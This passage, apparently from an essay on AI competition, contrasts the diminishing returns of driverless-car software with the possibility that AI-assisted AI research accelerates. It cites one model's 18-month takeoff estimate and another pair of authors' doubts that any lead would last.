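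Driving software gains less and less from each extra mile, so a company that falls a little behind can usually catch up. AI that helps with AI research might instead improve faster as it advances. At full speed in Gan's model, progress from automated engineering to superhuman science takes 18 months, and the second half of that progress takes only about three. A follower that fell six months behind near the end might never catch up, which would make a late pause much more dangerous than an early one. The same speed would leave a careless leader very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

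Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI self-improvement would give anyone a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing returns, limits on hardware and electricity, and rivals that soon enter the same cycle. Driverless cars do not improve themselves in this way, so their history cannot settle whether such a lead would last.
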